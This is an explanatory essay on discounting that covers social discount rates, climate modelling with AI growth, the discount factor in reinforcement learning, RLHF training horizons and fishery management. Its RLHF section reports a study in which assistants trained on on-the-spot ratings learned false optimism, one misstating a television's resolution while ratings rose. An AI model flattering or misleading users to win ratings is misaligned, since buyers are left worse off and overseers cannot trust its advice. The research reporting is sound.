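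Another way to check η is to apply it to people alive today. It measures how much less an extra pound does for a richer person, so it should apply between rich and poor people as well as between rich and poor generations. The Green Book, the British government's manual for appraising public spending, used 1 to compare generations and 1.3 to compare people. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both. At that value, an extra pound counts about 2.4 times as much for someone with half the income. Anyone who finds that ratio too high has a reason to lower η in the discount rate too.

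Freeman and Groom calculate the discount rate from welfare, using a version of the Ramsey rule, and get 1.875% for benefits that are certain to arrive. They settled on 2% after comparing this with bond yields of slightly over 2%, a survey of stakeholders and other countries' guidelines. They think people exaggerate the gap between the ethical and the market rate, at least for safe benefits, and the figures for Britain in 2026 support this view. The two methods still give different rates for an ordinary risky project, because the welfare calculation adds about half a point for risk and the market calculation adds 1.9 points.

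### Why an uncertain rate falls with distance

Suppose the right discount rate for the coming centuries is either 1% or 7%, with an even chance of each. The economist Martin Weitzman pointed out in the 1990s that an analyst should average the weights these rates give a later benefit, rather than average the rates themselves to get 4%, because the benefit is multiplied by its weight. The analyst can then find the single rate that gives the same average weight.

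| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Equivalent single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.508 | 0.707 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 0.137 | 0.000001 | 0.068 | 1.35% |

With continuous compounding, the first figure is 3.6%. After a century, the 7% case contributes almost nothing to the average, so the average weight is about half the weight at 1%. Spread over one or two hundred years, that halving reduces the weight very little each year, so the equivalent rate approaches the lowest rate that might be right. The $1 million of damage in a hundred years is valued at about $185,000 today, compared with about $20,000 at 4%, and the adviser recommends spending the $50,000.

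The argument depends on the uncertainty being lasting. If a coin toss set the rate at 1% or 7% each year, good and bad years would mostly cancel, and the equivalent rate would be about 3.9% at every time horizon. Freeman and Groom found this problem when they fitted models to British consumption from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary ups and downs in growth were too small and short-lived to lower the discount rate much. It fell substantially only when they allowed for uncertainty about which kind of growth the country would settle into for a long time. Many of the people they surveyed expect growth to fall gradually from 1.5% to 1% over the next century, and the historical data include long periods of even slower growth.

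Averaging can also seem to show the opposite, that the discount rate should rise over longer periods. A dollar invested for a century grows to about $2.70 at 1% and about $868 at 7%. The average, about $435, corresponds to a yearly return of 6.3%, and this return rises as the period gets longer. The economist Christian Gollier raised this puzzle, and he and Weitzman later resolved it. People in the 7% future are probably far richer than people in the 1% future, so an extra dollar does them less good. When the calculation weights each outcome by how much good an extra dollar does there, both ways of averaging give a declining rate.

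For Britain, Freeman and Groom recommend 3% for the first thirty years, 2.5% for years 31 to 75, and 2.25% for years 76 to 125. These are forward rates, so each applies only to the years in its own band. The divisor for a benefit in year 100 is therefore 1.03^30 × 1.025^45 × 1.0225^25, or about 12.9, and a benefit of £1 million in that year is worth about £78,000 today. At a flat 3%, it would be worth £52,000. Beyond 125 years, they recommend that analysts estimate the effects on welfare directly instead of using a schedule, because small errors in the rate compound until they outweigh everything else.

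A schedule like this can make an adviser reverse its recommendation even when nothing but the date has changed. For example, an adviser comparing £100 in year 40 with £170 in year 60 discounts the twenty years between them at 2.5% today, so it prefers the £170. If it restarts the same schedule in year 40, those become the first twenty years and are discounted at 3%. Waiting would then be worthwhile only for about £181, so it recommends taking the £100. If the rates decline because of uncertainty, the remedy is to update the schedule with the forty years of evidence about growth, which restarting the old schedule would ignore.

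### What experts recommend and what governments use

*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje, 2018) surveyed more than 200 experts, mostly economists. The median rate they recommended for safe benefits was 2%, which more than three-quarters of them found acceptable. Most of the experts did not simply apply the Ramsey rule to reach their own figure. The same team, with Nesje as lead author, later surveyed philosophers and published a paper whose title states the finding, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*.

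That is much more agreement than the gap between Stern and Nordhaus would suggest. At 2%, the million dollars in a hundred years counts as about $138,000 today, which again supports spending the $50,000. But people who reach 2% by different reasoning will disagree about the rate when growth changes. The surveys and the British review are also not fully independent, since Freeman and Groom worked on all three.

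Governments have been slower to agree. In Circular A-4, the White House budget office tells US agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies must report results at both 3% and 7%. The lower rate represents how people trade present for later consumption, and the higher one represents the return on private capital before tax. A revision in November 2023 replaced both with 2%, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 text. An adviser that follows the restored text would find the $50,000 measure just worthwhile at 3%, where the damage counts as $52,000, and far from worthwhile at 7%, where it counts as about $1,150. Under the 2003 text, agencies may also add a lower rate when effects span generations.

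Britain used a social discount rate of 3.5% until 2026. In September, the Treasury announced a cut to 3% (Parashuraman, Reuters), and the Chancellor confirmed it in the October Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five more in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

The two British figures differ less than the reasoning behind them:

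| | δ | η | g | Rare disasters | Safe rate | Risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Green Book | 0.5% | 1 | 2% | none | 2.5% | 1% | 3.5% |
| Freeman and Groom | 0.5% | 1.25 | 1.5% | −0.5% | 1.875%, set at 2% | 1% | 3% |

The old growth figure was the average from 1949 to 1999, and the British economy has since grown more slowly. The entry for rare disasters reflects how the possibility of a severe slump lowers the discount rate for safe benefits. Suppose consumption will either double or halve, with an even chance of each, and η is 1. An extra pound will then be worth either half as much as today or twice as much, which averages 1.25. A guaranteed future pound is therefore worth more than a pound today, even though consumption is expected to rise by a quarter on average.

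The entry for risk is 1% in both rows, but its meaning has changed. In the old rate it was an allowance for catastrophe, which combined the risks of extinction, individual death and projects becoming obsolete in unspecified proportions. Freeman and Groom instead justify it by whether a project's benefits come when people are rich or poor. In the example with doubling and halving, a toll bridge that earns £100 only if the economy doubles has an expected return of £50, but it counts as £25 because the money comes when people are rich. A store of pandemic equipment that saves £100 only if the economy halves has the same expected return, but it counts as £100. Most public projects resemble the bridge a little, so they get a higher rate. For projects like the store, Freeman and Groom recommend 1.5%, at which £1 million in thirty years counts as £640,000 rather than £412,000.

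An adviser that uses the 3% rate must therefore not also lower its valuation of the bridge because the benefits come in good times. It must still account for the chance that the bridge becomes obsolete, but under the new reasoning it does this in the forecast of benefits.

Freeman and Groom want the discount rate to cover only delay and this one kind of risk. They would put everything else, including inequality between regions and the growing scarcity of nature, into the estimates of the benefits. An adjustment for health can go in either place. The old Green Book discounted health at 1.5% instead of 3.5%. An analyst gets almost the same present value by letting the money value of health rise by 2% a year and discounting it at 3.5% like everything else. The second method is easier to check because the assumption about health is written where a reader will look for it.

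They would also stop testing projects at several discount rates. Instead, reports on projects that affect later generations would show the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that readers could discuss fairness separately. A single rate stops each department from picking the one that suits its project. But the case for omitting other rates is weaker for an AI adviser, because it can instantly calculate the rate at which its recommendation would change, and the people it advises may not share the Treasury's view. It could give the official answer first and then state that rate.

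An AI assistant would need to know which official discount rate is current. One that learned about British appraisal from text written before autumn 2026 has seen 3.5% almost everywhere and may well give that figure without being asked. A benefit of £1 million in thirty years is worth £356,000 today at the old rate and £412,000 at the new one.

A government can also undo the effect of its discount rate with another rule. The same British Budget says that new power generation will get support only where it lowers bills. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Budget 2026* (2026) notes that the lower discount rate strengthens the case for long-lived infrastructure, but that a narrow test of near-term bills would favour projects that pay back quickly over nuclear power and long-duration storage. A planner that applied the bill test first would reject projects before considering their later benefits,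 so the discount rate would have no effect on those decisions.

### When the recommendation concerns growth itself

So far, the adviser has taken the growth forecast as given. But some recommendations change the growth rate, and the discount rate changes with it. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) study such a case in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*. They start from DICE, Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate, in which an imaginary planner decides how much to consume, invest and cut emissions to maximise discounted welfare. They add an AI industry that raises productivity, uses a lot of energy and helps people adapt to warming.

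The DICE-AI model has two scenarios. If AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, income per person grows by about 2.1% a year in the second half of the century. If AI works like a new industrial revolution, growth reaches 4.1% by 2100. Without strong climate policy, the first scenario adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 and the second adds 0.8°C.

Ye and his co-authors ran the model with four discount rates: the mean that economists recommended in a survey (their standard value), the mean that philosophers recommended, the rate in the 2016 version of DICE, and Stern's rate. These seem to be rates of pure time preference, since the model applies the discount factor to each period's welfare, not its money. The model itself then accounts for the effect of growing wealth.

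The best carbon price depended mainly on the discount rate and on how much warming harms the economy, and much less on assumptions about AI's own emissions. The assumption about damage had the largest influence on every outcome examined, ahead of the discount rate. The amount of warming also depends heavily on which of the two futures arrives. Debates about what carbon should cost should therefore address discounting and damage before the electricity used by data centres.

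The two futures also show how growth affects the discount rate under the Ramsey rule. With Freeman and Groom's δ and η, and without their adjustments for disasters and risk, growth of 2.1% gives a social discount rate of about 3.1%, and growth of 4.1% gives about 5.6%. If each growth rate lasted a century, $1 million of damage at the end of it would have a present value of about $46,000 with the lower growth and $4,200 with the higher. A different forecast about AI can therefore change the present value about elevenfold under the same ethical assumptions, a difference large enough to account for much of the gap between Stern and Nordhaus.

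It would be a mistake to conclude that fast growth makes climate damage unimportant, because the damage grows too. In the model without strong climate policy, a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2100 does about $376 of harm in the slower future and $4,107 in the faster one, again about eleven times as much. Over the seventy-five years from 2025 to 2100, the difference between the two discount rates reduces present value only about sixfold, so the harm in the faster future still counts for more today. (This exaggerates the discounting, if anything, since growth in the faster future takes decades to reach 4.1%.)

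Fast growth from AI lowers the best carbon price in the early decades and raises it later, to $557 a tonne in 2100, compared with $356 without AI. An adviser that updated the growth forecast in its discount rate but not its forecast of damage would get the later prices wrong. Freeman and Groom found a similar mismatch in Britain, where the discount rate assumed 2% growth but some departments used other growth rates to forecast the benefits of their projects.

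## The discount factor inside learning and planning systems

The planner in DICE multiplies each later period's welfare by a discount factor. Programs that learn by trial and error do the same with later rewards, but engineers usually choose the factor to make the program learn well, not to reflect a view about later welfare.

In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Engineers call its rule for choosing actions a policy. The program adjusts the policy to make the discounted sum of rewards as large as possible:

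return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the reward for the step after that, and so on. Economists would call this a present discounted value, as Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. He adds that economists have to infer people's utility from their choices, whereas the builder of a learning system simply writes the reward down. So γ puts weights on whatever the builder decided to reward, whether that is landed fish, clicks or welfare.

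### Why engineers discount

Suppose a program runs forever, and one policy earns 1 per step while another earns 2. Without discounting, both totals are infinite and the program can't compare them. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the totals are 100 and 200. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts this reason for discounting with the interest rates that economists usually have in mind.

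Discounting also helps the calculation converge. Many algorithms start with a guess at each state's value and repeatedly update it to the reward plus γ times the current guess for the next state. If the program has an accurate model of its environment, each full round of updates multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, which guarantees that the error shrinks only if γ is below 1. Cutting the error to 1% of its initial size takes at most about 44 rounds when γ is 0.9, 460 when it is 0.99 and 4,600 when it is 0.999.

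The third reason is noise. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) discusses a bound on how much a program loses by learning from limited data with a low γ. One part of the bound is the loss from short-sightedness, which more data cannot reduce. The other part is sampling error, which grows with 1/(1 − γ)², so lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts it about a hundredfold. When data are scarce, a program trained with a low γ can therefore do better even when judged on long-term results. Denis warns that such bounds are often too loose to be informative.

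A newer use of discounting is to save computation by shortening the reasoning that language models write before they answer, as in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In a hypothetical case, one method is always right and takes 200 tokens (pieces of words), and another is right 90% of the time and takes 100. If γ applies to each token, the reliable method has the higher expected discounted reward only when γ is above about 0.9989. Below that, training favors the shorter, less accurate method.

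These technical reasons for discounting do not bear on how much later welfare matters. Any γ below 1 makes the sum finite, so the need for a finite sum does not favor 0.99 over 0.9999. The γ that gives acceptable convergence and noise depends on the available computing power and data. An engineer who chose γ on these grounds alone would use a lower value for a town with poor records than for one with good records, though later residents matter equally in both towns. If γ is meant to allow for a risk such as extinction, it should be based on an estimate of that risk.

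The γ used in training can differ from the γ used to judge the result, and Denis distinguishes the two in his notation. A water authority could let its engineers train with whatever γ works best, as long as they then compare the finished policies at the authority's own discount rate.

### From steps to years

A discount factor means nothing until someone says how long a step is. With n steps in a year, the weight left after a year is γⁿ, and the yearly rate is 1/γⁿ − 1. For a γ of 0.99:

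| Length of a step | Weight left after a year | Yearly rate | γ that would give 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.99 | 1.0% | 0.971 |
| Month | 0.89 | 13% | 0.9975 |
| Week | 0.59 | 69% | 0.9994 |
| Day | 0.026 | about 3,800% | 0.99992 |

So a γ of 0.99 is a mild discount in a program that sets yearly fishing quotas but an extreme one in a program that plans day by day. Plan B's 300 in fifty years would count as about 180 with yearly steps and as practically nothing with daily ones. If someone switched a planning tool from yearly to daily decisions without changing γ, outcomes decades away would have almost no effect on its advice.

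The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which engineers call the effective horizon. It is 10 steps at a γ of 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, and at 0.99 they carry about 37% of the total weight. When γ is close to 1, small changes in it have large effects. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that going from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of an endless stream of constant rewards by more than 10%, because the horizon grows from 100 steps to 111.

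A fixed end date, like that of the 33-year fishing plan, really does cut the weights off.

A one-step ranking objective is the extreme case, in which γ is zero. According to Rawat, some engineers treat recommendation as a contextual bandit problem, where the program receives data about the user, shows an item and records a click or a rating. This formulation assumes that the item doesn't change the user's future state, so the system solves the same one-period problem repeatedly. Rawat calls this assumption a modelling choice, not a fact about the world.

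Suppose a provocative post gets 5 points of reaction today and a patient explanation gets 4, but the provocative post leaves the user a little more jaded and lowers reactions by 0.3 points in each of the next ten sessions. A one-step objective leaves out those later losses and ranks the provocative post first. An objective that includes them ranks the explanation first if γ is above about 0.79 per session. It still counts only reactions, so a higher γ doesn't add welfare to the score.

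### Two loops

Schneckenreither gives a small example, adapted from earlier work, in which γ alone decides the best policy. An office robot can go round a printer loop, which takes five steps and pays 5 at the end, or a mail loop, which takes ten steps and pays 20. The printer averages 1 per step and the mail averages 2. (Schneckenreither prints the mail reward as 10, but his averages and his threshold both require 20.)

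Over ten steps, the robot can do the printer loop twice or the mail loop once. Write x for γ⁵, the weight on a reward five steps away. Two printer loops are worth 5x + 5x², and one mail loop is worth 20x². The mail loop is better when 15x² exceeds 5x, which means when x is above one third. Every later block of ten steps repeats the comparison, so the robot should deliver mail if

γ > (1/3)^(1/5) ≈ 0.803

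With a discount factor of 0.75, the ten-step totals are 1.47 for the printer and 1.13 for the mail. With 0.9, they are 4.70 and 6.97. A robot trained at 0.75 would fetch printouts forever and earn half the reward it could, even though its training record would show that it had found the optimal policy.

If each step took a year, the switch would come at a discount rate of about 25% a year, far above the rates economists recommend. If each step took ten years, it would come at about 2.2% a year. Plans A and B tied at that same rate, because both comparisons involve a factor of three over fifty years.

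Choosing a high γ doesn't solve the problem in general. If the loops took 200 and 400 steps and gave rewards of 200 and 800, the averages would still be 1 and 2, but the robot would prefer the longer loop only when γ was above 0.9945. With the popular setting of 0.99, it would choose the printer, which has the lower average. For any γ below 1, long enough loops can produce the same error.

### Optimality without a chosen discount rate

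One response is to drop γ and maximise the average reward per step over an endless run. This picks the mail loop however long the loops are. Engineers call this average the gain of a policy and write it as the limit of (total reward over N steps)/N as N grows.

Average reward is a seriously flawed measure of welfare because no single event affects it. Sealing the chemical dump has one cost and one benefit, and both come to zero when averaged over an endless number of years. An adviser that maximizes average reward would therefore rank sealing the dump and leaving it open equally. It would also accept any temporary sacrifice, however terrible, for the slightest permanent gain.

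A finer criterion, bias, breaks ties between policies with the same long-run average reward by adding up how far each reward lies above or below that average. Suppose one policy repeatedly pays 2, 0 and another repeatedly pays 0, 2. Both average 1. The running total of differences from the average alternates between 1 and 0 for the first policy, and between −1 and 0 for the second. Their biases are the midpoints, 0.5 and −0.5, so the first policy is better.

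The strictest standard comes from the mathematician David Blackwell. A policy is Blackwell optimal if, for some threshold γ* below 1, it is best from every starting state at every discount factor from γ* up to 1. Denis notes that such a policy always exists when the numbers of states and actions are finite. In the office example, the Blackwell optimal policy is the mail loop, with γ* at about 0.803. In the dump example, it is sealing, because 300γ²⁰⁰ exceeds 100 whenever γ is above about 0.9945, which corresponds to a discount rate below roughly 0.55% a year. In the reasoning example, it is the shortest method among those most likely to be right.

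Blackwell's standard should appeal to an adviser that sets pure time preference at zero, because it gives a definite answer over an endless future without requiring the adviser to pick a rate. But the standard isn't quite neutral about time. If two policies deliver the same single unit of welfare, one this year and one next, it ranks the earlier one higher because that policy is better at every γ below 1. A strictly neutral adviser would rank them equally.

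Reaching a Blackwell optimal policy is harder than defining one. In Denis's main example, a program can stay put and collect a tiny reward at every step, or cross a long stretch with no rewards to reach a place where it collects a large reward at every step forever. If the tiny reward is a tenth of the large one and the crossing takes 100 steps, discounting favors crossing only if γ¹⁰⁰ is above 0.1, which requires a γ above about 0.977. If the crossing takes 1,000 steps, the threshold is about 0.998. Denis proves that choosing a γ that is certain to be high enough requires knowing the distance and both rewards. If any one of the three is unknown, any choice of γ may be too low.

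Even with γ above the threshold, a learning algorithm may not find the better policy. Learning algorithms stop when their estimates are accurate to within some tolerance, and near the threshold the good and bad policies have almost the same value. Denis calculated γ* for a small artificial problem and trained a standard algorithm with γ less than one ten-billionth above it. In all five runs, after about 26 billion steps each, the algorithm learned to take the tiny reward. With γ at 0.85, about 0.003 higher, all five runs found the better policy. In both cases the two policies differed in value by far less than the tolerance, so the algorithm wasn't guaranteed to find the better one even when it did. Five runs on an artificial problem show that this failure can happen, but they don't establish how often it happens in practice.

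Pushing γ closer to 1 creates another difficulty. Schneckenreither splits the value of a state into three parts:

value = average reward/(1 − γ) + bias + a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1

The first part is the same for every state in most problems, so it doesn't help the program choose, but it soon becomes much larger than the rest. In the example with payments of 2, 0, 2, 0, the program has to distinguish an action worth 100.50 from one worth 100.48 when γ is 0.99. At 0.999, the values are around 1,000 and differ by 0.002. An algorithm that learns from noisy samples will often get the comparison wrong.

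Schneckenreither's remedy is to learn the average separately, subtract it, and compare what is left. His program found the best policy in all three of his small test problems, and standard discounted learning did not. One of the problems was deciding which customers to admit to a queue. He argues that the difficulty is worst in business planning, where nearly every step brings a profit or a cost, and mild in games, where most moves give no reward until the end. Environmental planning resembles business, since a forest or a fishery yields something every year.

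### Does consistency require a fixed γ?

Pitis asks a more basic question, which is whether an agent with consistent preferences has to discount at a constant rate at all. The things it compares are prospects, each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from there, and lotteries between prospects. He proposes seven axioms:

- Asymmetry: if p is better than q, then q is not better than p.
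- Negative transitivity: if p is not better than q, and q is not better than r, then p is not better than r.
- Independence: if p is better than q, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third prospect.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q better than r, some lottery between p and r is better than q, and some other lottery between them is worse.
- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: two policies that lead to the same process from a state are equally good there.
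- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks plans for the next stage the same way just before an action as just after it, while the outcome is still unknown.
- Horizon continuity: following a policy for n steps and then switching to another comes ever closer in value, as n grows, to following the first policy forever.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility. From all seven, Pitis derives a rule for what an action is worth:

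utility = R + Γ × expected utility of what follows

R and Γ may both depend on the state and the action. The axioms allow a constant γ but don't require it. Γ can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. For example, the discount rate of −1% that the Ramsey rule gave for a shrinking economy means a factor of about 1.01.

Pitis gives an example of reasonable preferences that no constant γ can represent. A walker follows a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path, and can jump down a level but never climb. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the high path 50 and the middle path 0. Pitis fits a model with a γ of 0.9 to the best plan from each level. In the fitted model, staying on the high path is worth −30 and staying on the middle path is worth −20, so their order is reversed, as it is with every other constant γ.

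This matters less if the system always finds the best policy. Pitis proves that, for any γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives the correct values for the best policy and for each single departure from it. The reward for an action has to be its true utility minus γ times the expected utility of the state it leads to. With γ at zero, for instance, a designer could give the dump adviser an immediate reward of 200 for sealing, the whole undiscounted net benefit, and it would act as if it didn't discount the future at all. Netflix and Pinterest do something similar when they reward early signs of later engagement. The value of γ alone therefore doesn't show how much weight a system gives to the future.

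But real systems rarely find the best policy, and the reward that ranks the best policy first can still rank the others in the wrong order, as it does in the cliff example. An adviser choosing between two flawed plans might therefore pick the worse one.

The axioms don't settle the ethical dispute over discounting. Horizon continuity is a mild form of impatience, because it makes events beyond some distant date almost irrelevant. Someone who refuses to discount an endless future would reject this axiom, and Pitis offers no argument that they must accept it.

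### Rating single answers and whole conversations

Developers commonly train AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, or language models standing in for them, compare answers, and training makes the assistant more likely to produce the kind they preferred. If they judge each answer on its own, a delayed effect can influence training only if the rater foresees it and cares about it. Effects that appear later in the conversation or after it ends therefore tend not to influence training.

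*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first kind. A clarifying question looks unhelpful on its own because it answers nothing, and its benefit appears a turn or two later. In this method, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The method scores each whole conversation on task success and how well the assistant engaged the user, minus a penalty for length, and gives the reply the average score of the conversations that follow from it.

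In one case, a user asked for a program to split a text file into words. One reply immediately supplied code with unrequested steps that turned out to be wrong, and another asked what the user wanted. A judge that scored single answers preferred the code, while the new method, which looked two or three turns ahead, scored the question much higher. Looking further ahead generally improved results, but Wu and colleagues recommend a fixed horizon of only two turns as the best balance between benefit and the computation required.

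On document editing, coding and mathematics, the trained model (a version of the small Llama-3.1-8B) beat the best untrained alternative by an average of 18.5% on task performance, in relative terms. In mathematics, it solved 16.5% of problems, compared with 12.5% for the alternative. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%. On a separate set of questions, the model asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but its extra foresight also led to needless questions when the request was clear, and it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

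The length penalty matters because training on whole conversations with a score for engagement alone could teach an assistant to keep people talking, which would repeat the feed's problem.

For effects after the conversation ends, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied assistants that advise shoppers. A rater who judges the advice on the spot has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant's own words shape that prediction. Training on such ratings therefore rewards false optimism. In simulation, ratings went up as training proceeded while the shoppers' actual outcomes got worse, and one model told a customer that televisions had a resolution they lacked. Liang and colleagues instead showed the rater a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating. They then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people:

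| Assistant trained on | Rating on the spot (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

True utility is −1 for a product that fails the buyer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings, though one left its users worse off than if they had bought nothing.

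A higher γ would not have fixed this. Liang and colleagues define the user's utility as a discounted sum over the period after the conversation, but an on-the-spot rating is given before that period begins, and γ can't give weight to an outcome that produces no reward. A simulated outcome removes the incentive to flatter even if it is inaccurate, because the assistant can't change it by talking, but it must be accurate for the advice to be good. It is easy to simulate whether a television has a certain resolution, and people in the study learned the answer within minutes.

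A request for help cashing in a pension early is a harder case. An assistant trained on single answers will probably explain the procedure. One trained to look two turns ahead may first ask about the user's debts and age, because knowing them improves its later replies. One trained on simulated outcomes may mention the tax bill, if the simulation includes it. A poorer retirement in twenty years affects the training only if the simulation runs that far and the rater gives those years some weight.

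## Harvested stocks, permanent loss and scarcity in ecological planning

Unlike money invested at a fixed 5%, a fish stock grows at a rate that depends on how many fish remain, and it cannot recover once they are all gone. The discount rate therefore determines how many fish a planner should leave in the sea, and that number can be zero.

### The best stock at a given discount rate

The mathematician Colin Clark worked out the basic case in 1973. One owner controls the whole stock, the price of fish never changes, and catching them costs nothing. Each year a stock of size S grows by

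G(S) = rS(1 − S/K)

Here K is the largest stock the sea can support, and r is the yearly growth rate of a stock so small that its members don't compete for food. The stock grows fastest when its size is K/2. Fishery managers call the catch at that point the maximum sustainable yield, because it is the most anyone can take year after year.

The owner has to decide whether to catch one more tonne now. Sold and invested, it earns ρ tonnes' worth of money a year forever. Left in the sea, it changes the stock's yearly growth by G′(S), the slope of the growth curve, and the owner can catch that extra growth every year. At the best stock the two returns are equal:

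r(1 − 2S/K) = ρ, so S* = (K/2)(1 − ρ/r)

Under the rule, fish, like any other asset, must match the going return. *Optimal Management of Renewable Resources with Growing Demand and Stock Externalities* (Berck, 1979) describes it as a capital market rule.

Suppose K is 100 thousand tonnes and r is 8%. The best stock is then 37.5 at a discount rate of 2%, 18.75 at 5%, and zero at 8% or more. The calculation behind these figures is simple enough to do by hand. Starting from a full sea, the owner catches everything above the chosen stock at once and takes the yearly growth from then on. In thousands of tonnes, and counting later catches at their present value:

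| Stock kept | Catch now | Catch each later year | Total at 2% | Total at 5% | Total at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2.00 | 150 | 90 | 70 |
| 37.5 | 62.5 | 1.88 | **156** | 100 | 81 |
| 18.75 | 81.25 | 1.22 | 142 | **106** | 93 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | **100** |

This species can grow by at most 8% a year, and money invested at 10% grows faster, so a planner using a 10% discount rate is calculating correctly when it recommends catching every fish. Any objection must be to the discount rate or to what the planner counts.

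Slow-breeding species are the ones at risk. At the 7% discount rate that American agencies still have to report, the best stock of this species is 6.25, while the best stock of a species that grows by 50% a year is 43. Forecast economic growth also affects the best stock, because the Ramsey rule includes it in the discount rate. The two forecasts of AI's effect on growth gave discount rates of about 3.1% and 5.6%, which would put the best stock at about 31 and 15 respectively.

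In a learning program, the length of a time step can determine whether any fish survive. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the optimal stock is about 44 for yearly steps but zero for monthly ones. With a γ of 0.9, it is zero even for yearly steps. An engineer who chose 0.9, or 0.99 with monthly steps, to make training converge could end up with a program that maximizes its objective by fishing the species to extinction.

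### Harvest costs and the value of living fish

Real boats burn fuel, and scarce fish usually take longer to find. Diekert (2013), in *Optimal management of renewable resources*, gives the general rule. The owner should compare the discount rate with everything a tonne of fish earns by staying in the water:

ρ = growth slope + yearly rise in the net price + harvest cost saved ÷ net price

The net price is the selling price minus the cost of catching one more tonne, and its rise is measured as a percentage. The last term is there because a larger stock makes every later catch cheaper.

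Suppose fish sell for 1 per tonne and cost 10/S per tonne to catch, where S is the stock. Catching a tonne costs 0.2 at a stock of 50 and 1, the full sale price, at a stock of 10. With a discount rate of 8%, the best stock is now 25 instead of zero. The stock never falls below 10 at any discount rate, because catching fish below that level would lose money. Diekert describes the same limit, in which an extremely impatient owner fishes until no profit is left.

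Economists once disagreed about how much protection this gives. Smith concluded that harvesting a slow-growing species to extinction could be best for society. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, showed that this conclusion depended on special assumptions about how boats catch fish. Under the more usual assumption, which goes back to the economist H. Scott Gordon, even a very slow-growing species should survive. Sinn also notes that Clark had made his own result conditional on the price staying above the cost of catching a fish, even as the stock dwindles to nothing.

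Some species meet that condition. Diekert contrasts fish that spread out over a fixed area, and so become harder to find as their numbers fall, with fish that school tightly. A shrinking school occupies less water but stays just as dense, so once a boat finds it, the boat catches as much as before. Better equipment also weakens the protection that scarce fish get from being costly to catch. If new sonar halves the harvest cost to 5/S, the best stock at 8% falls from 25 to about 17.

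The owner may also value fish that stay in the sea, because divers pay to see them, seabirds eat them, or people are glad they exist. If each living tonne is worth v a year and a caught tonne sells for p, the rule becomes G′(S) + v/p = ρ. Valuing the living stock at 3% of its selling price every year therefore has the same effect as lowering the discount rate by three percentage points.

| Discount rate | Best stock, costless harvest | With harvest cost of 10/S | With living fish valued at 3% of price |
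|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 55 | 69 |
| 2% | 37.5 | 45 | 56 |
| 5% | 19 | 33 | 37.5 |
| 8% | 0 | 25 | 19 |
| 12% | 0 | 19 | 0 |

At a discount rate of 5%, the owner should stop fishing entirely once living fish are worth 13% of their price each year. The best stock in the last column still falls to zero at high discount rates, because the calculation values the last tonne no more than any other. If the value per tonne rose without limit as the fish became rarer, the best stock would never be zero. A puffin colony counts in this calculation only if v includes the value of the colony's food.

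### Thresholds and losses that nobody can reverse

Logistic growth has a comforting feature that many real populations lack, which is that a tiny stock always recovers if people leave it alone. Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023), in *Pretty Darn Good Control*, use a classic model without that feature. They subtract from the logistic growth the fish that a fixed number of predators eat:

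growth = rX(1 − X/K) − βHX²/(c² + X²)

X is the stock, H is the number of predators, β is the most fish each predator can eat and c sets how quickly predators reach that limit. When H is in a middle range, the stock can settle at either a high level or a low one. If the number of predators rises beyond a critical point, the stock can no longer stay at the high level and drops to the low one. Reducing the predators to their old number does not bring the fish back. Random bad years can also push the stock down to the low level, even when the number of predators stays below the critical point.

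The risk that a stock will collapse below an unknown threshold can lead a planner to protect more fish at a low discount rate but catch them all at a high one. Suppose again that harvesting is costless, and that the stock collapses if it falls below some level that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50, with the remaining fish dying uncaught. At a 2% discount rate, the best stock rises from 37.5 to 50, where a collapse is impossible. At 5%, it falls from 18.75 to zero, because a stock of 18.75 would now probably collapse, and keeping a safe stock of 50 is worth only 90, compared with 100 for catching everything today. Harvest costs or a value on living fish would weaken the case for catching everything.

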